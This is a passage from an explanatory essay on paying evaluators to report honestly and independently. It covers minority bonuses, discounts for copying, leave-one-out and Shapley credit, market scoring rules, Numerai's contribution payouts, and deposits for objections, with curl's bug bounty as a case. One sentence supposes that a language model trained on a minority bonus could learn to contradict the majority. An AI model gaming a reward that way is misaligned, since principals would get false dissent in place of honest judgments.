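| Being right, from a shared pot | $30.25 | $1.00 | $7.00 | $15.00 |
| Being right in a minority | $7.37 | $0 | $0 | $3.00 |
| The group's verdict being right | $2.63 | $1.24 | $7.00 | $7.00 |

The minority bonus solves the opening problem because the reviewer who found the fault now earns much more by reporting it. But it also pays the other reviewer to invent a fault. The shared pot has the same defect in a milder form, because she gains by dissenting whenever she thinks the majority has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

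Only the plain bonus for being right makes honesty pay better in both situations, but it leads everyone to look at the same evidence. An incentive scheme therefore has to get evaluators to examine different evidence and to report honestly what they find, and the best reward for one task can be bad for the other.

Keeping the votes secret helps only partly, because the reviewer can often guess the majority's answer. If nine programs in ten are sound, the majority will usually vote "sound". A fine for wrong dissent would also help. With a fine equal to the $10 bonus, the reviewer who is 70 per cent sure that the majority is right would lose $4 on average by opposing it.

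### A discount for repeating earlier verdicts

Evaluations can't always be kept secret. Online reviewers, for example, can read earlier reviews. In *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, Mann (2022) derives how much to reduce the reward for agreeing with others to stop people from copying without rewarding them for contradicting their own evidence.

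Suppose half of all programs are faulty and each reviewer finds one clue, which is right two times in three. The first two reviewers have said "sound", and the third finds a clue that points to a fault. If the earlier votes reflect independent clues, each doubles the odds of "sound" and her own clue halves them, leaving odds of 2 to 1. With a fixed $10 bonus for being right, she expects $6.67 for agreeing and $3.33 for dissenting, so she agrees. Every later reviewer would do the same, so their clues wouldn't affect the votes either.

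Under Mann's rule, the reward for an option halves each time somebody chooses it. A third correct vote for "sound" would pay $2.50, while a first correct vote for "faulty" would pay $10. The third reviewer now expects $1.67 for agreeing and $3.33 for dissenting, so she votes "faulty", as her clue suggests. If her clue had pointed to "sound", the odds would have been 8 to 1 for "sound", and she would have expected $2.22 for agreeing and $1.11 for dissenting, so she would still have followed her clue.

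More generally, if each evaluator would be right alone with probability q, the principal divides the reward by

Q = q / (1 − q)

for every earlier vote for the same option. Each such vote multiplies the odds by Q and divides the reward by Q, so the two effects cancel. The total cost also has a limit. With Q = 2 and a first reward of $10, the company never pays more than $20 per program, however many reviewers vote.

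In Mann's model, agents who earn a fixed reward and can see earlier choices are right more often on average than agents who choose alone, but their majority is wrong more often, because an early mistake can spread through the whole group. With the discount, each agent is right only two times in three, as if choosing alone, but a majority of 25 such agents is right about 96 per cent of the time. A principal who also judges reviewers on their individual accuracy would penalise them for the independence that the discount rewards.

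To set Q, the company has to know how difficult the task is. Mann finds that a range of discounts improves on a fixed reward, and that the range is wider for easier tasks and larger groups. If the discount is too steep, the contrarian problem returns. Suppose the reward for an answer falls to a fifth after each vote for it. If the first reviewer says "sound" and the second finds a clue that also points to "sound", the second expects $1.60 for saying "sound" and $2.00 for saying "faulty". The minority bonus cuts the reward for joining a majority even further, to zero.

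Mann also assumes that both answers are equally likely at first. If nine programs in ten are sound, the first reviewer should say "sound" whatever her clue indicates, and the discount doesn't change that. The company could fix this by making the starting reward for a correct "faulty" nine times the reward for a correct "sound".

### Evidence from people who could see the group's answer

Few of these predictions have been tested on people. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) reports one partial test, in which 141 people in 23 groups answered 16 questions by marking places on a map of London. Everyone answered once in private and then gave a final answer. On half of the questions, a star on a shared screen showed the group's average first answer before people gave their final one. People earned entries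 in a prize draw when their own answer fell in the right square of the map (individual pay) or when the group's average did (collective pay).

Under individual pay, the star drew people's answers towards the group average and made the group's final average less accurate. Bazazi and colleagues put the probability that these effects were real at 99.9 and 99.6 per cent. Under collective pay, the probabilities were only 73 and 69 per cent, which is little evidence of either effect.

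This fits Mann's account of a fixed reward, under which copying helps the individual and harms the group. But the evidence that pay made the difference is weaker than the title suggests, because a clear effect in one condition and an unclear one in the other don't establish that the two effects differ. When the researchers compared the pay conditions overall, the probability of a difference was 76 per cent for diversity and 65 per cent for error. Because that comparison includes the questions without a star, on which nobody could copy, it would understate any real difference, but it still can't show that one exists.

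Bazazi and colleagues also object to theories that favor rewarding minority opinions. To aim for such a reward, people need to know what the others think, and that knowledge leads them to conform. The experiment didn't include a minority or shared reward, so it doesn't show whether the extra pay would outweigh the tendency to conform. The collective bonus looks promising for groups of four to eight. In a larger group, one person's answer would hardly affect the result, so the bonus would give each member little reason to work.

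### Paying for improvements in the group's answer

A reward for contribution tries to direct the benefits of a collective bonus to the people who produced them. Wang, Su, Wang and Plotkin (2025), in *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*, compare rewards for experts, for niche experts and for "reformers", whose opinions move the group's prediction towards the truth. In a follow-up, Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, give the reformers' reward as

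π = Y_A (Y − Ŷ),

where Y_A is the individual's opinion, Y is the truth and Ŷ is the group's prediction. If the prediction is too low, people with higher opinions earn more, and if it is too high, people with lower ones do.

The outdated checklist made the five reviewers' average estimate 21 hours too high. If the repair takes 40 hours, the most accurate of the five, who said 50 hours, gets a reward of 50 × (−21) = −1,050. The newcomer who guessed 30 hours too low said 10 hours, so her reward is 10 × (−21) = −210. In the model, people copy whoever earns more, even when both rewards are negative, so they would copy her although her estimate is three times as far from the truth as his. If too many of them did so, the group's estimate would fall below 40 hours and higher estimates would start to earn more.

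This also explains why the reward handles correlated evidence. In the long run, a reviewer who relies on a clue earns the average product of that clue and the group's error. Once the group has made full use of the clue, the group's remaining errors have no linear connection to it, so using it, or another clue that duplicates it, earns nothing more. A reward for individual accuracy, by contrast, pays the thousandth user of a checklist as much as the first. Under the contribution reward, when no clue has a linear connection to the remaining errors, all strategies earn the same and the copying stops. The same condition defines the best-fitting line in linear regression.

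The reward adapts to change for the same reason. If new software makes the checklist misleading, the group's errors become correlated with it again, and reviewers who lean against the checklist start to earn more, even if nobody has noticed that it is out of date.

For yes-or-no problems in which each factor has a fixed weight, Wang and colleagues prove that copying under this reward steadily reduces a measure of error that weights wrong verdicts by how lopsided the vote was. The proof doesn't require the factors to be independent. In their simulations, the group became nearly perfectly accurate whether there were 10, 50 or 100 factors.

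With yes-or-no votes, however, the reformers' reward is almost the same as the minority bonus. If "sound" counts as +1 and "faulty" as −1, everyone receives zero when the group is right. When the group is wrong, dissenters receive 2 and everyone else loses 2. In a large group, people who copy the highest earners would therefore make the same moves under either reward. This suggests that minority rewards can tolerate more correlation than Mann and Helbing's proof covers. The advantage of the reformers' reward is that it also works when evaluators give numbers or express opinions of different strengths.

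It also has the contrarian problem. The reviewer who is 70 per cent sure of the known majority expects to lose 0.6 by joining it and to gain 0.6 by opposing it. She can also gain by exaggerating numerical estimates. In the repair example, the newcomer would have earned more by saying zero hours than by saying 10. The formula works for people who copy successful strategies, but it isn't safe to publish as a pay rule for people who will try to exploit it.

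### Paying only for votes that could matter

Some faults also depend on a combination of clues. Suppose a program has two components, each in an old or a new format, and it works only if the formats match. A reviewer who sees just one component is right half the time, however she votes. Adding up such votes doesn't help, and Wang and colleagues prove that no reward can make a single vote of this kind solve the problem.

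Dividing reviewers into groups can solve problems that depend on combinations. Suppose the right verdict is "sound" only when two components are both new or both old. One group could say "sound" only if both are new, another only if both are old, and a third could always say "sound". The majority of the three group verdicts is then always right. But reviewers can find such an arrangement by copying one another only if the reward depends on whose vote made a difference. Wang and colleagues therefore give the reformers' reward only when an individual's opinion could tip the verdict of that individual's own group. In simulations with about 10,000 agents in 101 groups, this method reached 92 to 97 per cent accuracy on four test problems with two factors. With the same groups but the original reformers' reward, accuracy was no better than chance on problems that depend on combinations.

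Tipping the verdict can mean either that removing a reviewer's opinion would change the verdict or that counting the opinion twice would. Using either definition alone improved accuracy in the simulations, but the two treat a reviewer who bluffs differently. Suppose three of the other four reviewers say "sound" and one says "faulty", and the fifth is 70 per cent sure that "sound" is right. If the company pays for opinions that would change the verdict when counted twice, she expects 0.6 for saying "faulty" and nothing for saying "sound".

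If the scheme pays an evaluator only when removing her opinion would affect the result, her vote matters only when the other four are split two against two. Otherwise she earns nothing whichever way she votes, so she has no reason to bluff. When the others are split, she expects −0.6 for saying "sound", which is what she believes, and −1.4 for saying "faulty", so she does best to vote for what she believes. A basic fee would have to cover these losses.

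The drawback is that most people receive no signal most of the time. Wang and colleagues find that adding layers of groups raises the accuracy a population can reach, from 57 per cent with two layers to 87 per cent with three on a problem with six factors. But the extra layers also slow learning, because fewer opinions matter at each layer. The reviewer who spots the hidden fault would face the same problem. If her four colleagues all say "sound", her vote changes nothing and earns nothing, even though she is right. To reward her, the company would have to use an aggregate that moves with each report, such as an average probability, or pay for her objection separately.

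### Which target suits which conditions

When evaluators already have different information and can report without seeing one another's answers, a principal should usually pay for accuracy with a proper scoring rule. This is simple and doesn't reward bluffing. To prevent everyone from using the same evidence, the company in the first example can assign the checks itself. It could, for instance, assign 40 per cent of the reviewers to the main check and 20 per cent to each minor one. To do this, the company must know which checks exist and roughly how much each matters.

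If evaluators inevitably see earlier verdicts, a modest discount for repeating them is better than a fixed reward, provided the principal has some idea of how hard the task is. The principal can start with a small discount and increase it as long as the group's accuracy improves.

Rewards for rarity suit choosing evaluators better than paying them. A company could find the language models that were right in past cases where its panel was wrong. Giving those models more weight doesn't lead them to bluff, because the selection doesn't change how they answer. Training a model on a minority bonus is riskier, because a model that can predict the majority could learn to contradict it. Contests that pay only the winner raise similar concerns. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* reports a simulation in which all the players moved to the riskier of two options.

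Contribution is the best thing to reward when the relevant evidence is unknown, overlapping or changing, and when the principal will learn enough right answers to calculate each evaluator's contribution. The principal should measure how the group's answer would have changed without the evaluator, since paying for dissent whenever the group errs brings back the incentive to bluff. In a small team whose members trust each other, a bonus for the group's result may be enough, and nobody has to work out who deserves the credit.

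## Calculating contribution when the answer becomes known

Once the principal learns the right answer, it can calculate each evaluator's contribution. An evaluator's *leave-one-out contribution* is the aggregate's loss without her minus its loss with her, so it is positive if she made the aggregate more accurate.

Suppose three reviewers check a developer's claim that a program is sound, and each states the probability that the claim is false. Two say 0.2, and the third, a dissenter, says 0.8. The company uses the average, 0.4, as its forecast. An engineer then finds a fault, which shows that the claim was false, so the forecast's Brier loss is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Without the dissenter, the average would have been 0.2 and the loss 0.64, so she contributed 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Without either one of the other two, the average would have been 0.5 and the loss 0.25, so each of them contributed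 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11.

If the claim had been true, the forecast's loss would have been 0.4² = 0.16 and the signs would have been reversed.

| Reviewer | Contribution if the claim is false | Contribution if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenter (0.8) | 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 | 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12 |
| Each of the others (0.2) | 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 | 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09 |

If such claims are false with probability p, the dissenter contributes 0.28p − 0.12(1 − p) = 0.40p − 0.12 on average. This is positive when p is above 0.3, halfway between the average report without her (0.2) and with her (0.4). If p is 0.4, her report is twice as high as it should be, but she still helps because the others' reports are too low. Unlike the minority bonus, this rule makes her lose money on average if she reports a fault when one is very unlikely.

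The dissenter's score on a single program is mostly luck. At p = 0.4, her average contribution is 0.04, but each result is either +0.28 or −0.12. The company would need about 100 similar programs before her average was two standard errors above zero.

### What the calculation rewards

Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, break the leave-one-out score into parts for forecasts that a principal averages and scores by squared error. Let eᵢ be evaluator i's error, S the sum of the other evaluators' errors and n the number of evaluators. The part of the score that depends on i is then

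−(eᵢ² + 2eᵢS) / n².

When the claim is false, the dissenter's error is 0.2 and the other two errors add up to 1.6. The first term lowers her score by 0.04/9 for her own inaccuracy. The second lowers it by 0.64/9, sixteen times as much, because her error is in the same direction as theirs. If her error had been in the opposite direction, the second term would have raised her score.

Kim and colleagues examined nine models that had forecast COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts for every week of 2021. For the week ending 25 December, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst accuracy score of the nine, at 123.4, compared with 20.4 for another model (lower is better). But it made the largest contribution, because it was the only model that predicted too many deaths, and including it offset the other models' tendency to predict too few.

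Such cases were exceptions. Among ten models compared over 109 weeks and all 50 states, the more accurate ones generally contributed more. But the most accurate model wasn't the largest contributor, and five of the ten made the combined forecast worse on average. One of those five was more accurate than two models that improved it. The ranking also depends partly on the researchers' decision to give missing forecasts the worst score for that week and place. *modelimportance* (2026) describes a software package for calculating such contributions.

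### Exaggerating against an average

Leave-one-out pay gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate when the aggregate is a simple average. Suppose the dissenter believes 0.4 after taking the other two reports into account. If she reports 0.4, the average is about 0.27, and she expects to contribute 0.022. If she reports 0.8, the average is 0.4, and she expects to contribute 0.040. Reporting 0.8 is her best option because her expected contribution is highest when the average equals her belief.

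In general, if the others average m, an evaluator who believes b does best to report

b + (n − 1)(b − m),

or the nearest possible probability. In a panel of ten whose other members average 0.2, somebody who believes 0.25 should report 0.70. A reviewer who really believed 0.8 in the three-person example should report 1.

One reviewer who exaggerates may do no harm, because if she has weighed her colleagues' evidence correctly, she moves the average to the best available estimate. But if every reviewer exaggerates, the company can end up with yes-or-no votes instead of the probabilities it asked for. For example, if three reviewers believe 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, hold to those beliefs, and each try to pull the average towards their own, they end up reporting 0, 0 and 1.

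A simulation by Kim and colleagues has the same property. The outcome varies around zero, two forecasters always predict −1 and −0.5, and a third predicts some value b. The leave-one-out formula gives the third forecaster a contribution of 0.31 for predicting zero, the most accurate forecast, and 0.56 for predicting 1.5, because an error of 1.5 exactly cancels the other two forecasters' errors.

Changing the aggregate removes this incentive. Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, considers evaluators who report what they know instead of a probability. The principal calculates the probability that their combined information supports and pays each evaluator the leave-one-out difference. An honest report makes that probability as accurate as the available evidence allows, so an evaluator can't expect to gain by misreporting. Conitzer proves that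 this holds even for an evaluator who knows what all the others know, provided the others report honestly.

Pooling evidence can give a very different answer from averaging. If half of all programs are faulty and the three reviewers each found an independent clue, reports of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to odds of 1/4, 1/4 and 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 1/4, so the pooled probability is 0.2, while the average is 0.4. But the company can pool the reports this way only if it knows how the clues are related. Conitzer acknowledges that a full version would need a list of everything evaluators might report and a prior probability for every combination, which makes it impractical in most settings.

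### Paying for each change to a forecast

Under the economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule*, evaluators take turns replacing a single public forecast with their own, so no average is needed. Once the answer is known, each evaluator receives the loss of the forecast they replaced minus the loss of their own. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) describes this as a proper scoring rule that participants share in sequence, and *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) also credits earlier work by McKelvey and Page.

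Suppose the company's opening forecast is a 0.5 probability that the claim is false. The first reviewer changes it to 0.2, the second leaves it there, and the dissenter changes it to 0.8.

| Reviewer | Change in forecast | Pay if the claim is false | Pay if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 to 0.2 | −0.39 | +0.21 |
| Second | None | 0 | 0 |
| Dissenter | 0.2 to 0.8 | +0.60 | −0.60 |
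| Total | 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.21 | −0.39 |

The dissenter can't affect the loss of the forecast she found. The rest of her pay is the Brier score of her own forecast, so she does best to state her real belief. If she believes 0.4, she expects to gain 0.04 by reporting 0.4 and to lose 0.12 by reporting 0.8, the exaggeration that paid well against an average.

The rule also caps the company's total payment. The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the total is the opening forecast's loss minus the final forecast's loss. If the opening forecast is 0.5, the total can't exceed 0.25, or $2.50 at $10 a point, however many reviewers take part.

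However, the final forecast is the last reviewer's belief, so if she is careless, nothing averages out her mistake. Reviewers can also owe money, so the company has to collect deposits, and someone who can't afford a large loss may not move the forecast all the way to her belief. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proposes a version for people with limited budgets. Each participant deposits a budget and states a belief, and the mechanism moves the forecast towards that belief only as far as the deposit can cover. Participants do best by stating their budget and belief truthfully.

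### Misleading others in repeated rounds

The argument for honesty assumes that each reviewer cares only about the current report. If she can return later, she may want her colleagues to make mistakes that she can correct for a profit.

Conitzer gives an example that fits the program whose two components must have matching formats. One reviewer sees the first component and another sees the second. The second component is in the new format with probability 0.51, and the forecast probability of a mismatch starts at 0.5. If the first component is in the new format, the chance of a mismatch is 0.49, so the first reviewer should lower the forecast to 0.49. The second reviewer can then infer the first component's format, compare it with the second's, and move the forecast to the correct value, 0 or 1.

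Suppose she raises the forecast to 0.51 instead. The second reviewer concludes that the first component is old. If his own component is new, he infers a mismatch and moves the forecast to 1. She knows that his inference is wrong, so she moves it to 0 and collects the maximum payment of 1. Her false report cost her an average of only 0.0003. The deception works only while he trusts her, and once he stops, her honest reports no longer help him either.

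Even a participant who never lies may delay revealing evidence. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) considers a market where Alice can act first and last, and Bob acts in between. If their evidence overlaps, Alice can do best by revealing hers at once, because Bob would otherwise collect the reward for the shared part. If each person's evidence is more valuable when combined with the other's, she can gain by waiting until Bob has revealed his. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves more generally that when the evidence overlaps strongly enough, everyone reveals theirs at the first opportunity in every equilibrium. It also proves that everyone is truthful at their last opportunity, whatever the evidence.

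The simplest remedy is to give each reviewer one turn, in an order the company draws at random. A probability may still not convey what a reviewer knows. For example, if both formats were equally likely, the forecast would stay at 0.5 even though the two reviewers could settle the question by talking.

For such cases Conitzer proposes that some participants report information in ordinary words and others turn it into probabilities. Each time someone supplies a fact, the forecasters revise the public probability, and the supplier is paid according to how much the revision improves the score. The forecasters are paid under their own market scoring rule. A software reviewer could then describe a suspected fault without giving a probability. Conitzer doesn't test the design, and the supplier's pay depends on whether the forecasters understand the report.

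### Sharing credit among overlapping evaluators

The order of reports affects how much each reviewer earns. In the honest version of the matching-formats example, the first reviewer earns an average of 0.0001 and the second about 0.25, although neither observation was useful without the other. The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an evaluator's contribution over every possible order, which removes the advantage of going second.

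The next table uses the earlier reports of 0.2 (A), 0.2 (B) and 0.8 (the dissenter, D), and the claim is again false. The company starts at 0.5 and averages the reports as they arrive. In the order A, D, B, for instance, the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The losses are 0.25, 0.64, 0.25 and 0.36, so A contributes −0.39, D +0.39 and B −0.11.

| Order | A (0.2) | B (0.2) | D (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
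| A, B, D | −0.39 | 0 | +0.28 |
| B, A, D | 0 | −0.39 | +0.28 |
| A, D, B | −0.39 | −0.11 | +0.39 |
| B, D, A | −0.11 | −0.39 | +0.39 |
| D, A, B | −0.21 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| D, B, A | −0.11 | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.29 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to −0.11, the amount by which the group did worse than the opening forecast. Leave-one-out contributions generally don't add up to the group's overall gain or loss. In this example they total +0.06, even though the group made the forecast worse.

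The Shapley value is most useful when evaluators duplicate one another. In another of Conitzer's examples, two reviewers have the same clue and a third has a different one. Either clue alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and both together raise it to 0.9. The table shows what the reviewers would earn if the company pools the evidence and the event happens.

| Pay for | Each reviewer with the shared clue | Reviewer with the other clue |
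|---|---|---|
| Own improvement on the opening forecast | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value | 0.067 | 0.107 |

When two reviewers find the same clue, paying each for their own improvement pays for that clue twice. Leave-one-out pay gives them nothing for it, because removing either reviewer leaves the clue in the pool. If both then stop looking, the company loses the clue. The Shapley value divides the credit between them and pays the third reviewer more. Reviewers with nearly the same evidence share credit in much the same way, and each also earns something for whatever is new in their own.

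Under this division, a reviewer who alone had the shared clue would earn 0.12, whereas the pair earns 0.133 in total, so she could gain a little by reporting it through two accounts. She could also gain by learning a colleague's clue and presenting it as her own. Leave-one-out pay wouldn't reward this copying because the clue is already in the pool.

With a simple average, the Shapley value also reduces exaggeration without eliminating it. In the orders where an evaluator goes first, the forecast is her report alone, so a large exaggeration lowers her pay. If the other two each report 0.2, an evaluator who believes 0.4 maximizes her expected pay by reporting about 0.47, compared with 0.8 under leave-one-out pay.

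The main drawback is the amount of calculation, because the principal has to score 2ⁿ combinations of n evaluators for every question. That is 1,024 for ten evaluators and more than a million for twenty. Kim and colleagues consider this practical for fewer than about ten models. A principal with more can estimate the value from a random sample of the orders in which models could be added. In the COVID-19 data, leave-one-out and a version of the Shapley value ranked the ten models similarly, but five had negative scores under leave-one-out and only two under the Shapley version. This is because it is easier for a model to improve a small group than one that already includes all the others.

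### Numerai's Meta Model Contribution

Numerai, which runs a hedge fund, has paid outsiders for stock-market predictions based on their contribution. In August 2026, it paid $356,930 in its digital token, NMR. Participants submit predictions and may *stake* NMR on them, depositing tokens that they lose if the predictions score badly. The fund trades on a stake-weighted average of the submissions, called the Meta Model. Gains and losses change the stakes, so participants whose predictions contributed more in the past can have more influence on the Meta Model later.

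Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* defines a score for how much a submission could add to this average. The calculation first ranks the predictions and puts them on a standard scale, so that only their order matters and participants can't exaggerate by using larger numbers. It does the same to the Meta Model. It then subtracts the part of the submission that the Meta Model already explains, and measures how well the remainder matches the outcome. If p is the submission, m the Meta Model and t the outcome measured from its average, the remainder is

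r = p − m (p · m) / (m · m),

and MMC is the average of r × t across all stocks. Here p · m is the sum, over all stocks, of one prediction multiplied by the other.

For example, take four stocks whose predictions are already on the standard scale:

| Stock | Meta Model | Submission | Part already explained | Remainder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.25 |
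| 3 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.50 |

The average of submission × outcome is 0.375, the same as the Meta Model's score. Of that, 0.300 comes from the part the Meta Model already explains, and only 0.075 is MMC. That 0.075 is still valuable, because the Meta Model doesn't distinguish stock 1 from stock 2, or stock 3 from stock 4, and an equal mixture of its predictions and the submission would be exactly proportional to the outcomes. A copy of the Meta Model would have an MMC of zero.

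MMC measures whether the fund would benefit from giving a submission slightly more weight, not how much it would lose by leaving the submission out. If the Meta Model were perfect, every participant's MMC would be zero, even for someone whose removal would ruin the model. A participant in the forum discussion *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024* objects that the fund would then pay nobody for the work behind its best result. A reply points out that most stakes are so small that removing one participant hardly changes the score, and that participants can calculate MMC themselves, whereas a leave-one-out version would require other people's private predictions.

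### Changes to Numerai's payout rule

Numerai has changed its measure of contribution several times. According to Numerai's *MMC(2)*, the original MMC was a leave-one-out score, and the fund replaced it with the remainder method before paying for MMC.

The next measure, True Contribution, came closer to what the fund wanted to improve, its profits. A program called an optimiser turns the Meta Model's predictions into a portfolio while limiting various risks, so a prediction that scores well may hardly affect what the fund buys. Numerai first tried removing each participant in turn, rebuilding the portfolio and comparing the returns. This gave people with no stake a score of zero and people with small stakes a score near zero, however good their predictions were.

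The final version calculated how fast the portfolio's return would change as a participant's stake increased. To make the result less dependent on who else had staked, it set a random half of the stakes to zero, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Repeated estimates were 99.5 per cent correlated.

Numerai later abandoned True Contribution. Its *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* explains that participants couldn't see how their scores arose, and that the scores depended on optimiser settings that changed from time to time and differed between its funds. Participants could also choose which scores to stake on. Many large stakers chose CORR, a plain accuracy score, and kept earning while their True Contribution was persistently negative. Stakes had returned an average of 30.65 per cent over a year in which the Meta Model and the fund did poorly.

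Numerai first planned to pay for MMC alone. Some participants warned that everyone would then chase whatever the Meta Model was missing, making it drift from one neglected pattern to another. The four-stock example shows this incentive. If the participant submitted only the unusual part of her prediction, on the standard scale, her MMC would rise from 0.075 to 0.125, while her own score would fall from 0.375 to 0.125. *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024) quotes the rule that took effect in January 2024, which kept a smaller reward for CORR.

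| Rounds opening from | Weighted score | Weight on contribution relative to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC | 4 |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC | 3 |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC | 5 |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC | 4 |

Numerai (2026) announced the second rule, and Numerai's *Staking* describes the last two. The larger multipliers since August 2026 came with a new staking system, in which participants divide their tokens among overlapping rounds instead of using one stake for all rounds. NCORR and NMMC are versions of CORR and MMC calculated after removing known patterns from the prediction, such as those common to a country or an industry. With these scores, Numerai therefore pays only for information that the fund doesn't already have.

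Under the November rule, the weighted score is the participant's return on the stake, up to a gain of 200 per cent or a loss of 100 per cent. A participant with an NCORR of 0.02 and an NMMC of 0.005 gains 8 × 0.02 + 32 × 0.005 = 0.32, or 32 per cent. Scores of −0.02 and −0.03 give −1.12, so the participant loses the whole stake. For rounds from 14 November, Numerai's *Scoring* also sets out a reduction in gains for predictions that change a lot between rounds. If the distinctive part of a submission has an average rank correlation of 0.8 with the distinctive parts of the participant's recent submissions, the participant keeps about 54 per cent of any gain.

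Numerai said it returned to MMC partly because the fund's performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC. That isn't strong evidence that the payout rule caused the stability, because the data, the participants and the markets also changed over those years, and no comparable fund kept the old rule.

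## Setting the price of a single objection

The reviewer in the opening example has only one fault to report, which her colleagues missed, and her vote alone would not change the majority's verdict. The company could instead pay for the objection itself, once an engineer confirms it. The price has to be high enough to bring out objections like hers, but if anyone can object for free, the engineers may spend their time refuting guesses.

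### How sure a reviewer should be

Suppose each objection requires a deposit D. If the company upholds the objection, the reviewer gets her deposit back and a reward R. If the company rejects it, she loses the deposit. When she thinks the chance of being upheld is p, she expects to gain

pR − (1 − p)D,

which is positive when

p > D / (R + D).

With a reward of $100 and a deposit of $25, a reviewer expects to gain from an objection if she thinks its chance of being upheld is above 25/125, or 0.2. The reviewer who is 90 per cent sure of the hidden fault she found expects to gain $87.50 by reporting it. Her expected gain doesn't depend on what her colleagues noticed, so she has no reason to keep quiet.

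The reviewer who was 70 per cent sure that a known majority was right would also object, if she can name the fault she suspects, because a 30 per cent chance of a fault earns her $12.50 on average. Under the minority bonus she would have claimed a fault at a chance of 1 per cent, but now she would not object below 20 per cent. Since an objection is only a request for a check, a 30 per cent chance may well be enough to justify one.

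Whether it is depends on what a check costs. Suppose a check takes $200 of an engineer's time and catching a real fault saves the company $1,000. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 0.2, which is also the reviewer's threshold. If a check costs K and a real fault is worth V, the two thresholds match when

D = RK / (V − K).

The right deposit is 20 cents for a fault in a hospital system that is worth $100,000 to catch, and $400 for a display glitch worth $250 to catch. The $400 deposit makes objecting worthwhile only for reviewers who are at least 80 per cent sure.

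The effort of writing up an objection raises the threshold. If it takes $10 of the reviewer's time, p must exceed (25 + 10)/125, or 0.28. She also has to search for objections. Suppose she spends $60 of her time searching each program, finds something worth reporting in one program out of ten, and is right half the time. To break even on rewards alone, she would need $1,245 per upheld objection. But with a $25 deposit, a reward that large would lower her threshold to under 3 per cent. The company would do better to pay a basic fee for the search and use the reward and deposit only to set the threshold.

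A deposit can also shift checking from the company to the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has a suspicion with a 30 per cent chance of being right, the reward is $100, and a $10 test would settle the question. Ignoring the cost of writing the report, without a deposit she expects $30 if she reports at once and $20 if she tests first, so she leaves the test to the company. If she must put down a $25 deposit, which she loses if she is wrong, reporting at once is worth $12.50 and testing first is still worth $20, so she runs the test. In general, she tests first when the test costs less than (1 − p)D, where p is the chance that she is right and D is the deposit.

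This assumes the company judges objections correctly. If it wrongly rejects one valid objection in ten, the reviewer has to be 22 per cent sure instead of 20. Reviewers who dislike risk, or who doubt the company's fairness, will want a larger margin.

### Free reports at curl

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting security faults, usually without requiring a deposit from them. The project behind curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, ran one from April 2019 to January 2026 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, somewhat more than 15 per cent of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent.

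Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning plausible reports that people generate with language models and don't check, along with worse reports from people generally. Over the first five and a half years, curl's rewards averaged $1,220. At that average, a report with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth $61 and one with a 1 per cent chance is worth $12, which is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. If failed reports had forfeited a deposit of about $215, a report would have needed a 15 per cent chance of success to break even.

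Each report occupied three or four maintainers for at least half an hour, and sometimes for up to three hours. Even if every report took three people only half an hour, they would spend about 10 hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15 per cent of reports are real, and 30 hours when 5 per cent are. Stenberg also noticed that polished reports were the worst, because crude ones take only minutes to dismiss.

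Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI, and 15 to 16 per cent were real vulnerabilities. If about two reports a week arrived in 2025, the number that weren't vulnerabilities had risen from roughly 1.9 a week to 3.4, although more of these now identified ordinary bugs.

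The end of payment may not explain the better quality. Asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Money also can't fully explain the earlier flood, because comparable open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the reason. His figures aren't enough to separate its effect from that of AI tools, which first made bad reports easy to produce and then good ones.

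### Deposits and fees

People repeatedly suggested to Stenberg that curl charge for reports. He objected that international payments are complicated, that refunds and disputes create more work, and that a fee would exclude some people with legitimate findings. Newcomers are the most likely to be excluded, because they may not have the money and don't yet know how the project distinguishes a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

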